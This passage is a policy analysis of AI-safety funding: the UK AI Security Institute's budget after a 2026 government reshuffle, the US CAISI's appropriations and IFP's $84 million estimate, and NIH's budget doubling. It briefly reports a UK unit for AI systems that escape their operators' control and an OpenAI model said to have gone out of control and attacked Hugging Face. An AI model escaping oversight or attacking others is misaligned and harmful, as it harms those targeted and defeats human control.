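The institute changed departments before it got its second large funding increase. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes the change as scattering responsibility for technology across government. The institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI, with its £9.22 billion budget, went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganization takes twelve months, or about three generations of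 frontier models (*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, Computer Weekly).

On October 24, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute as part of a larger AI package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The package also included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. It passed £700 million on Budget day, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), after the Chancellor, John Healey, added £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their operators' control.

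How much the institute grows depends on how many years the £120 million covers, which the Treasury did not specify when it announced the sum. Spread over three years from 2027–28, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over four years from 2026–27, it would raise the budget to £90 million. Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget for that year only. All three increases are far larger than the single-digit growth that incrementalism predicts, but they would support very different hiring plans.

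The announcement also left open where the money comes from. The £120 million is new to the department if the Budget raised its spending limit, but the department may instead have to find the money within its existing limit. Healey's general assurance doesn't settle this. HM Treasury promised in *Budget 2026* (2026) that all the Budget's policies are "fully funded over the forecast", but that could be true whether the money came from taxes, borrowing within the government's fiscal rules or another program.

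Several features of British budgeting make the source hard to trace:

- Parliament votes on broad blocks of spending. In DSIT's memorandum the notable changes ran to £100 million or more, and an extra £40 million for one institute is easy to lose among them.
- Plans for single programs aren't binding. DSIT described its research figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money between years, and out of programs that underspend or disappoint.
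- The institute has changed departments. Its existing £60 million a year has to move with it, so a rise in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet's limit would mix transferred money with any new money.
- Ministers often announce a total for several years without the yearly amounts. The £240 million of 2025 came out in June, and the public could not tell that it was a cut until the end of October.

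It is not yet clear whether the £120 million is additional spending or money moved from other programs. The next good evidence should come early in 2027, when departments ask Parliament to approve changes to the current year's budgets and explain transfers between departments. If the funding starts only in 2027–28, that evidence will come later.

### Cuts to research in the same Budget

Whatever the source of the £120 million, public research lost money on the same day, because the Budget cut capital spending. British accounts treat research as capital spending, even when the money pays for scientists' time. The government's Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 had already taken 1 percent from every department's capital budget over four years, and the Budget took a further 1 percent for 2027–28 to 2029–30. Coe (2026) estimates in *The Budget* that the two cuts will cost the new science and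 business department around £1 billion out of £62 billion. UKRI receives the largest part of that department's capital.

One percent of £62 billion is £620 million, and a second 1 percent on three of the four years adds roughly £465 million. Coe thinks it won't be clear how the department will divide the loss among its programs until next year's spending review. UKRI must also concentrate a separate £1 billion on "big bets" in favoured regional clusters. That money stays within research, but the projects that would otherwise have received it will lose out.

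The government openly took the capital money for defence, so on this evidence it would be wrong to blame AI safety for the cuts. The institute is no longer in the science department, and £120 million is about an eighth of what that department loses. The two decisions still compete in a looser sense, because both depend on how much the Treasury is willing to spend or borrow. The government could have used the £120 million to make the research cut smaller.

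Scientists' representatives have mostly made similar arguments about defence spending. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK budget 2026*, Alicia Greated, who runs the Campaign for Science and Engineering, accepted that defence needed money but feared that departments would treat research as more expendable than buildings and equipment. She asked for oversight so that research "doesn't become a sacrificial lamb". Andrew Morris, president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, welcomed the Budget's support for innovation but expected a tight spending review in 2027 and asked the government to maintain research funding.

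A similar worry came up earlier at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 the science secretary proposed focusing it on defence and national security. That November, a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers would stop the new cyber-defence program from affecting the institute's other AI research (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The minister answered that the changes would build on the institute's existing strengths, which does not guarantee that the other research would keep its funding.

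People who want the money spent on other science have a reasonable argument about value. £120 million is more than half the annual core funding of the National Academies, which support individual researchers. It would nearly cover a year of the National Measurement System, which keeps the country's standards for weights, time and other quantities. The institute's supporters can reply that universities have no early access to unreleased models, so the same money wouldn't buy the same tests there. They would be defending the institute's usefulness while conceding that the money had other uses.

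### Credits from the companies the state tests

The largest private contribution in the October package goes to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Companies will therefore supply up to two thirds of the lab's £300 million.

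Model credits are prepaid use of a company's AI systems. They can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and they can be spent only with the company that issued them. A firm normally counts them at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to run the models. £200 million in credits is therefore worth less to the lab than £200 million in cash, though it may still buy far more computing than the government would have paid for. The credits also take no money from other public programs.

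Unlike a levy, the credits are voluntary. The communications regulator Ofcom can charge internet companies fees by law, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose how much to give and can decline to renew. If the lab builds its methods around their models, it will face a large bill or a difficult change of supplier when the credits run out. The government hopes to add philanthropic money over time, which would reduce this risk.

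The more serious concern is about testing. The lab is an independent nonprofit, separate from the AI Security Institute, and it won't judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safe to release. But the same government sponsors both bodies, and the institute has no regulatory powers, so it depends on agreements with these companies to test their models early. A minister told the House of Lords, in a debate on Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute has early access because developers respect it. A company that disliked a critical report could in theory delay the institute's access to its next model, and ministers who valued the credits would have a reason not to object.

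There is no sign that the donations have compromised the institute's work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities found by the British institute in the documents they publish with new models. It also helps that the two large donors are rivals and that neither could end the institute's work alone. It would be safer to give the institute a legal right to test models, so that its access didn't depend on goodwill, and to publish the terms of the credits. Britain already avoids the most direct form of dependence by paying for the tests themselves out of taxes.

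### Why the budget could grow

The plainest reason is that the institute's budget is small. Its £240 million settlement was 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research over the same four years. A Chancellor can increase the institute's funding by half without provoking organized opposition, even if the money comes from other programs. Nobody can identify a grant they lost because of the increase, whereas the pensioners Pierson described knew what they had lost.

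Ministers at the top of government also wanted the institute to grow. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on October 12, Narayan (2026) called the institute "a brilliant part of the British state". The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gave the institute a part in planning for serious incidents involving AI agents. The extra money followed twelve days later. A cabinet system can quickly supply the kind of defender a program needs under the spending coalition model. But the wider package also included plenty of money for particular places, such as chip design in Edinburgh, an AI centre in Manchester and £30 million for partnerships with regional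 mayors.

It is less clear how much multi-year settlements help. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the long-term security of the 2025 plans, the first multi-year research budget since 2022. The institute's planned funding was £60 million a year, though DSIT could still change it. Its American counterpart has about a sixth of the funding and depends on yearly appropriations. A multi-year plan should make it easier to hire engineers for several years at a time. But the settlement held the institute's funding flat, and the growth came from a Budget that departed from the settlement.

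Changing "safety" to "security" in the institute's name may also have helped, though the evidence is mixed. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that it better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Four months later, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) put security first among national priorities and raised the intelligence agencies' budgets by £600 million in real terms. The new name put the institute in a good position to benefit, yet the same review cut its budget by 9 percent. The name may have protected the institute from a deeper cut, but it didn't bring growth by itself.

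Between the two decisions, public attention rose before funding did, as punctuated equilibrium predicts. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the October money to concern over security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Stan's (2026) *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* reported that flaws in widely used web software had taken government websites across Europe offline in the week before the announcement. Narayan's speech referred to the "extraordinary predictions" that the public had heard from AI companies and their employees.

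It is less certain that the money will stay once attention moves on. The institute has survived changes of plan under three prime ministers, a change of governing party and the abolition of its department, and its core budget has stayed close to £60 million throughout the current settlement. The £120 million has no such record, and the Treasury will decide in the 2027 spending review whether it becomes part of the base budget or runs out, while also looking for money for defence.

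## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2023 to 2026

The American counterpart of the British institute has never had a large funding increase. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more toward national security risks and foreign AI models. Its yearly appropriation stayed at about $10 million through the change.

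### Three years at $10 million

CAISI received $10 million a year in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If prices rose 3 percent a year, the 2026 budget bought about 6 percent less than the 2024 budget.

In the explanatory statement that accompanies the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending. NIST may spend more than $55 million on AI if it finds the money elsewhere in its budget. The $10 million is a maximum with no minimum, so NIST could have given CAISI $4 million and still followed the instruction.

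The wording also makes CAISI compete with NIST's other AI researchers for money. If NIST spent exactly $55 million on AI and gave CAISI $27 million, funding for its other AI work would fall from $45 million to $28 million, a 38 percent cut.

In 2026, Congress could have increased CAISI's funding without cutting any other laboratory's budget in cash terms. NIST's research account, which pays for CAISI, rose by $169 million to $1,249 million that year, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*. About a tenth of that increase would have raised CAISI's funding from $10 million to $27 million, but it stayed at $10 million, much as Natchez and Bupp would have expected.

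The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government, also lent CAISI a total of $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026. On that basis, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, puts the center's operating budget at about $15 million a year. The fund approved the loan mainly for developing good practice and tools for testing AI models, which is a narrower purpose than CAISI's present one, but the work overlaps.

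The loan is a poor substitute for an appropriation. Agencies normally have to repay at least part of what they borrow, and the lender's own funding and legal authority are insecure. The fund's authority lapsed in December 2025 for the first time since 2017, which froze nearly $200 million for federal technology projects, according to MeriTalk. Lawmakers then agreed to give the fund $5 million for the whole government, half of what it had lent to CAISI alone. Its authority needed another extension in the September 2026 stopgap (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

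### Three proposals for fiscal 2027

The administration's request would give CAISI $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for expansion. The new money would pay for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. The White House formed an interagency task force within days of those releases. IFP argues that the request no longer matches the urgency.

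The House and Senate committees have each written their own version.

| Version | CAISI | NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 law | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | $1,847 million |
| Administration's request | $27 million | $854 million |
| House committee's bill | Up to $15 million, including chip-security grants | $1,300 million |
| Senate committee's draft | No figure in the committee's summary | $1,100 million, or possibly the research account alone |

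The House figure is no larger than what CAISI had in fiscal 2026 with the loan, though it is 50 percent more than CAISI had without it. It also has to cover a new grant program for chip security, which leaves less for engineers and computing time. If the grants took $5 million, CAISI would have $10 million for everything else, a third less than in 2026. The words "up to" again leave NIST free to spend less.

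The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft bill in mid-November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and doesn't mention CAISI. If the $1.1 billion covers all of NIST, the Senate would cut the agency by 40 percent, more than the House would. If it covers only the research account, the cut is about 12 percent. The smaller cut fits better with *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a comparison by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, in which the Senate keeps most civilian research accounts close to fiscal 2026 levels.

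### Why this growth is reallocation

Under the House bill, CAISI can grow only by taking money from other programs. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* puts the bill's total $670 million below fiscal 2026. NIST would lose $547 million, or 30 percent, and its research account would lose $249 million, or 20 percent. If CAISI's funding from that account rose by $5 million, the rest would have to fall by $254 million.

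CAISI's increase is therefore about 2 percent of what the other research programs lose. It accounts for little of the cuts at NIST, since the House would be shrinking the agency anyway. But the account is fixed, so the $5 million is money the other laboratories could have used.

The administration's request goes further in both directions, adding $17 million to CAISI's appropriation while taking $993 million from NIST. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended both parts of this policy at a House hearing on July 22, saying that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

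The Senate bill leaves more room because its total of $81.1 billion is about $3 billion higher than in fiscal 2026. The Senate could triple CAISI's budget without cutting any other program in the bill, but CAISI would compete with larger programs for that $3 billion. The Senate committee gives the Census Bureau $1.9 billion to prepare for the 2030 census, while the House holds it at $1.5 billion. The Senate gives the National Science Foundation $8.8 billion, and the House gives it $7 billion. If the two chambers settle on a total near the House's, negotiators will have to cut most of these increases, and they will decide on an extra $10 million or $20 million for CAISI in the same talks.

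### Waiting on a stopgap

None of these proposals is law. The current stopgap expires on December 11, and on December 8 House leaders released a replacement that would run until March 19, 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) describes the replacement as a way to avoid a large year-end package. The measure includes full-year budgets for Congress itself and for military construction and veterans' programs, but not for the Department of Commerce. According to CBS News' *House unveils short-term funding bill to avoid shutdown* (2026), the Senate wanted a broader deal. CAISI would gain from such a deal only if it included the bill that funds NIST.

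If Congress adopts the March date, CAISI will spend the first 170 days of the fiscal year at last year's rate of $10 million a year, or about $4.7 million in total. The administration's $27 million would have provided $12.6 million over the same days. Even if Congress then approves the full $27 million, CAISI will receive the remaining $22 million with only 195 days left in the year. An office that mostly hires specialists would struggle to spend that much so quickly. The chip-security grants would also have to wait because they are a new program.

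The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI's budget under the stopgap falls from about $15 million to $10 million unless it has loan money left over. Its funding could drop by a third in a year when every public proposal for the center is for the same amount or more.

The December text makes exceptions for several other programs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) provides an additional annual rate of about $22 billion for Navy shipbuilding, mostly submarines, and lets NASA spend its exploration money on a wider range of lunar equipment. According to Trapnell, the White House had earlier asked for extra money for defense, a missile shield and fighting wildfires, among other things. It had also asked Congress for $50.1 billion to modernize air traffic control, a request that grew by $20 billion in the five days around a nationwide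 halt to flights. A safety office can also benefit from an alarming event, but someone has to respond with a specific request while Congress is writing a bill.

### A law that could hold the budget down

A separate bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

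The bill's main benefit is permanence. Lutnick could change the center's name and purpose with an announcement, and a later secretary could close it. If the bill became law, only Congress could abolish the center, although an administration could still request no money for it. Like any authorization, the bill provides no money, and Congress has left many science authorizations partly unfunded.

The $20 million could even hold CAISI's funding down, because an authorized amount is also a ceiling, and a member of Congress could object to a larger appropriation. The administration has already requested $27 million for the first year the bill covers. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, meeting that request would require appropriators to exceed a limit written by CAISI's own supporters.

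Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed and that the answer should be clearer by the time the full House considers the bill. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he supported a higher figure but wanted one that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center can hire.

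On the same day, the committee approved bills that would have NIST run a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems, set up a pilot on documenting AI models, write guidelines on making federal data usable for training, and support research into the origin of digital content. If appropriators don't add money for these tasks, NIST would have to pay for them from the same research account that funds CAISI.

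The bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has also included it in a larger draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override many state AI laws. That could help the CAISI bill pass as part of a bargain, but it also gives CAISI supporters who want to keep state laws a reason to vote against it.

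### What $84 million would buy

The most detailed estimate of CAISI's needs comes from IFP. Its staff estimated how many people CAISI would need for each job that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Lutnick's announcement give it. To do this, they talked to members of AI testing organizations and looked at staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute. They then estimated the cost of two versions of the center.

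The limited version costs $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of American and foreign models for critical risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and write baseline standards. It couldn't do much with industry or foreign partners, and it couldn't help AI companies protect their technology from theft. The administration's $27 million request is close to the cost of this version. The equipped version costs $84 million a year and covers everything in the plan.

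IFP divides the equipped version's direct work into four parts:

- bringing frontier AI expertise into government, $3.5 million
- developing tests and standards, $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running the tests, $13.7 million
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, $10.2 million

These add up to $52 million. The remaining $32 million pays for leadership and support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing.

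The total depends largely on the cost per employee. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It adds 10 percent to staff costs for overhead, then adds 10 percent of the resulting sum for contracts and 8 percent of it for computing. An $84 million budget therefore pays for roughly 185 people. If the same ratios apply to the limited version, $26 million pays for fewer than 60.

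IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. The computing estimate looks weaker. Eight percent comes to less than $6 million a year, which isn't much for an office that has to run long tests many times on every important model. IFP explains that testers have to experiment with different setups to find out what a model can do. It also assumes that a test can last for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic when models improve quickly, because the government learns little from a test that every new model passes. If either assumption is wrong, the full job will cost more than $84 million.

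Other parts of the estimate may be too generous. The AI Action Plan is a list of recommendations, and a government short of money could decide that CAISI doesn't need to run hackathons or help build a national center for reporting AI-enabled attacks. The people who advised IFP work in AI testing, which gives them a reason to think it needs more staff. Obernolte's $100 million is in the same range, but he presented it as a judgment and did not say how he arrived at it.

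IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That appears too high. The British institute's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of the roughly £1.3 trillion that Britain's public sector spends. The same share of the $6.8 trillion that the US government spent in fiscal 2024 is around $350 million, which is still more than twenty times what CAISI has.

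### Where the money could come from

IFP's first choice is a larger appropriation, and its other suggestions differ mainly in who would end up paying.

The largest source of money within the executive branch's reach is NIST's research account. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to use about 70 percent of it, and suggests moving some of that to CAISI, particularly from AI projects at the Information Technology Laboratory. That laboratory also writes the encryption and cybersecurity standards that much of the world's software relies on. IFP notes that $84 million is less than half of the laboratory's budget, but if NIST took the extra $74 million from that laboratory alone, the cut could approach 44 percent. NIST could spread the loss more widely, but the money would still come from other work within the agency.

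The Department of Commerce also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically supplies tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time costs. It could pay for computing equipment or a short period of test development. Using it for permanent salaries would leave a funding gap when the money ran out, as with the technology loan.

Other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them, or lend it staff. Both would leave CAISI's appropriation unchanged, but a department such as Homeland Security would bear the cost. An agency that lends an employee without charge keeps paying the salary and loses the employee's work. IFP regards these as temporary measures that couldn't sustain even the limited version.

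Private donors are another possibility. The EPIC Act, introduced in the last Congress and again in this one, would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropies to support NIST's work. Congress has set up similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Donations wouldn't count against the spending limit of the bill that funds NIST, so they wouldn't require cutting any laboratory's budget. IFP envisions using them for fellowships and partnerships with industry, and it expects appropriations to keep paying for the core work.

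That restriction is sensible, because the most likely donors include the companies whose models CAISI tests. If the foundation paid for a fellowship program, those companies would gain little influence over test results. If it paid the testers' salaries, an AI company could threaten to stop donating after a bad report. Lawmakers might also treat donations as a reason to hold down CAISI's appropriation, as legislatures did with school budgets when schools received lottery money. The bill could reduce both risks by barring the foundation from paying for tests of a donor's products.

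IFP urges the administration to request $84 million for CAISI in its fiscal 2028 budget. The request would give negotiators a higher starting number without committing any money, but it seems unlikely to bind Congress, which has regularly departed from this administration's requests for NIST. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $830 million for the agency, and Congress provided more than twice as much.

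### The same $84 million at five levels

IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. That is a fair comparison of value, but the Air Force won't give up a jet, because defense has a separate appropriations bill. Which programs would lose money depends on who makes the decision, and the size of the loss varies enormously.

| Budget that has to absorb the cost | Size | $84 million as a share | Cut to everything else if it covers CAISI's extra $74 million evenly |
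|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI work, at its 2026 floor | $55 million | 153% | Impossible: only $45 million is left to cut |
| NIST's research account, 2026 | $1,249 million | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| All of NIST, 2026 | $1,847 million | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| The Senate's whole bill, 2027 | $81,100 million | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| All discretionary spending, 2024 | About $1.8 trillion | 0.005% | Too small to notice |

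A subcommittee could fully equip CAISI by cutting every other program in its bill by less than 0.1 percent. NIST's director, working within a fixed research account, would have to cut every other laboratory by 6 percent to do the same. If the House bill became law, the research account would be only $1 billion, and CAISI's $84 million would be more than 8 percent of it.

So the committees can fund CAISI with far less harm than the agency can, provided they raise NIST's total funding and direct the increase to CAISI. If they only instruct NIST to spend more on CAISI, NIST has to find the money in its existing budget. If an explanatory statement raised CAISI's ceiling to $84 million but left the research account unchanged, the subcommittee would take credit for supporting AI safety while the laboratories paid for it. The simplest check on any announced increase is whether the research account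 rose by the same amount.

In practice, a subcommittee would protect the FBI, the weather satellites and the census rather than cut evenly, and would take the $74 million from a few weaker programs, some of which would lose far more than 0.09 percent.

### Supporters in both parties, but few local ones

CAISI has an unusual range of supporters for such a small office. In Congress they include the Republicans Obernolte and Babin and the Democrats Lofgren and Trahan. In the White House, Kratsios supports it. Technology companies have also backed it. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organized a letter in which more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to write the institute into law.

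These supporters want different things. Kratsios spoke about bringing skilled people into government for short "tours of duty", because companies pay testers so much more. Obernolte emphasized the danger from AI. The day before the July hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, and he told the hearing that this "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". AI companies may prefer one expert federal office that tests models by agreement to many state regulators with legal powers, so they could support CAISI's existence without wanting it to have $84 million.

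Open opposition is hard to find, and no member of the science committee voted against the bill. The resistance comes from people who have other priorities for the same money, starting with the House appropriators, who describe their own bill in a summary as one that "right-sizes federal agencies". So far the enthusiasm has come from the science committee, which could authorize $20 million a year without cutting other programs because it doesn't hand out the money. To give CAISI an extra $12 million, the appropriators would have to take it from another program.

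Funding has also moved more slowly than in Britain, where ministers announced £120 million within weeks of a rise in public concern about AI security. The US administration asked for more money in April, new models alarmed officials in the spring, and the OpenAI incident followed in July. By early December CAISI was still spending at the $10 million rate, even though American attention had risen as punctuated equilibrium theory requires.

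CAISI lacks the kind of support that another program in NIST's budget has. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership funds centers in every state that help small manufacturers improve their products and processes. The administration tried to end its funding in fiscal 2026, but Congress kept it at $175 million. The administration again requested nothing for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats report that the House bill still keeps the program at $175 million while cutting NIST as a whole by 30 percent.

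The administration sought an increase for CAISI, but the same bill gives CAISI barely half of the amount requested. The bill keeps the partnership's full funding, which the president opposed. The spending coalition model predicts this difference because every House member represents manufacturers who use the partnership or could use it, while hardly any represent people who work for CAISI.

Local construction and research projects have similar protection. NIST's 2026 budget included money for an equipment center at Kansas State University, a biomedical training center at Hood College and a design hub at the Maryland Institute College of Art, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. The House bill for 2027 would provide $725 million of the $1,000 million research account for NIST's own research and measurement programs. That implies about $275 million for projects that members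 have chosen for their districts, more than eighteen times CAISI's maximum.

The comparison with the manufacturing program has limits. That program dates from 1988, and decades of use have given it a settled place in the budget that CAISI, at three years old, hasn't had time to establish. Members of Congress may also value manufacturing for its own sake. Local support has protected the program's base funding but hasn't increased it. The program has received $175 million every year since fiscal 2024, so inflation is reducing the real value of its budget at the same rate as CAISI's.

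CAISI could build local support by spending part of its budget around the country, for instance on university teams that develop tests. The chip-security grants in the House bill might have that effect, depending on who receives them. They would also use money that CAISI needs for its own staff, so the center could become safer from cuts but less able to do its main job of testing AI models.

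## Two attempts to double US science budgets: NIH and NSF

Local support has kept NIST's manufacturing centers funded, but it hasn't made their budget grow. Two much larger science agencies show what growth takes. Between fiscal 1998 and 2003, Congress nearly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most federal medical research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for university research in most other sciences. Since 2002 Congress has passed four laws authorizing rapid growth for NSF, yet after inflation its 2025 budget was only 2 percent larger than its 2003 budget.

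### How Congress paid for the NIH doubling

NIH's budget rose from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1998 to $27.2 billion in fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). It had been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year, then grew by at least 14 percent in each of the five years after 1998. Using a price index for medical research, whose costs usually rise faster than other prices, the service calculates that NIH could buy 68 percent more in 2003 than in 1998.

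In May 1997 the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution, offered by the Florida Republican Connie Mack, that called for doubling NIH's budget in five years. The resolution wasn't binding and no law guaranteed the money, so supporters had to win approval each year. Congress delivered the increase through five separate annual appropriations. After the first, the Congressional Research Service held a seminar for congressional staff on whether to continue. According to its summary, key legislators wanted to finish by 2003, while the Clinton administration preferred a slower pace.

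The legislators who cared most about NIH also wrote its budget. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee responsible for NIH's appropriation, and John Porter, an Illinois Republican, chaired the House equivalent until 2001. Even they struggled to win increases that would visibly take money from other programs. In 1997 and again in 1998, Specter and Harkin asked the full Senate to make room in its budget plan for more NIH funding, and the Senate refused both times. Senators had unanimously supported doubling NIH's budget, but they would not choose which programs should get less. Specter and Harkin then found the money while writing their subcommittee's bill.

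Outside Congress, the supporters included disease advocacy groups, scientific societies and universities. *Doubling Down* (Sampat 2024) describes how they placed newspaper articles around the country, using messages tested in polls, and recruited leading scientists to help. They argued that research would reduce the economic cost of disease and help the life science industry grow. The campaign had an advantage that Pierson's account of benefit programs would predict, since patients and their families are numerous, know which disease they want cured, and live in every district.

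The government could afford the increases because tax revenue was growing faster than spending. It ran a surplus of $69 billion in fiscal 1998, its first since 1969, followed by surpluses of $126 billion, $236 billion and $128 billion. But the surplus did not automatically make room for NIH. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 had capped discretionary spending through fiscal 2002, at a time when forecasters still expected deficits. Congress got around the caps in several ways:

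- It called predictable costs emergencies, which the caps exempted. For fiscal 2000 it did this with about $4.5 billion for the census, which the Constitution requires every ten years.
- It approved money for education and other programs in one year but made it available only in the next, so that it counted against the later year's cap.
- It barred NIH from committing $3 billion of its fiscal 2000 budget until September 29, 2000, the day before the year ended. The caps also limited the cash that agencies paid out each year, and this delay pushed the payments into fiscal 2001.

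For fiscal 2001 Congress stopped working around the cap on new spending authority and raised it from about $540 billion to $637 billion. The accounting devices had only moved costs into another year or outside the limits, which did little harm while the Treasury had a surplus. Taxpayers paid for NIH's growth in those years, and might otherwise have had a larger tax cut or a smaller national debt.

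The federal surplus ended before NIH's budget had finished doubling, but NIH still received its two largest increases in dollars in fiscal 2002 and 2003, when the government ran deficits of $158 billion and $378 billion. By then both parties had committed to finishing the doubling, and the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001 had provided another reason to spend. Research on defenses against biological weapons accounted for about $1.5 billion of the final increase. Agres (2003) reported in *Final 2003 funding* that Congress came within about $10 million of the $27.17 billion President George W. Bush had requested for NIH.

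### What happened after 2003

Growth dropped from 16.5 percent in 2003 to 3.2 percent in 2004 and 2.0 percent in 2005. In 2006 the budget fell slightly, its first decline since 1970.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget | In 2024 prices | Compared with 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7 billion | $29.9 billion | −40% |
| 2003 | $27.2 billion | $50.2 billion | |
| 2007 | $29.2 billion | $46.1 billion | −8% |
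| 2013 | $29.3 billion | $39.3 billion | −22% |
| 2015 | $30.3 billion | $39.0 billion | −22% |
| 2023 | $47.7 billion | $49.4 billion | −2% |
| 2026 | $47.5 billion | $45.1 billion | −10% |

The largest single cut came in 2013, when automatic reductions across the government took $1.6 billion from NIH. By 2015, its budget had less purchasing power than in 2001. Congress then raised the budget every year through 2023, with only a small part of the increase coming through a special fund created by a 2016 law. Even so, NIH has never regained its 2003 purchasing power.

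During the doubling, NIH funded 30 to 32 percent of the applications it considered, but the rate fell to 22 percent in 2005 and 19 percent in 2006. Paula Stephan's *How Economics Shapes Science*, quoted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), reports a similar decline in first-time success for R01 grants, NIH's standard awards to individual scientists. Early in the decade, 60 percent of funded R01 proposals had won on their first submission. By the end of the decade only 30 percent had, so most successful applicants were writing, and reviewers were reading, at least two versions of the same proposal.

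Universities had planned for more growth. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, campuses nationwide financed record amounts of construction during the doubling because they expected the money to keep coming. A laboratory building creates costs for decades, and a university that borrowed to build one needs its scientists to win grants.

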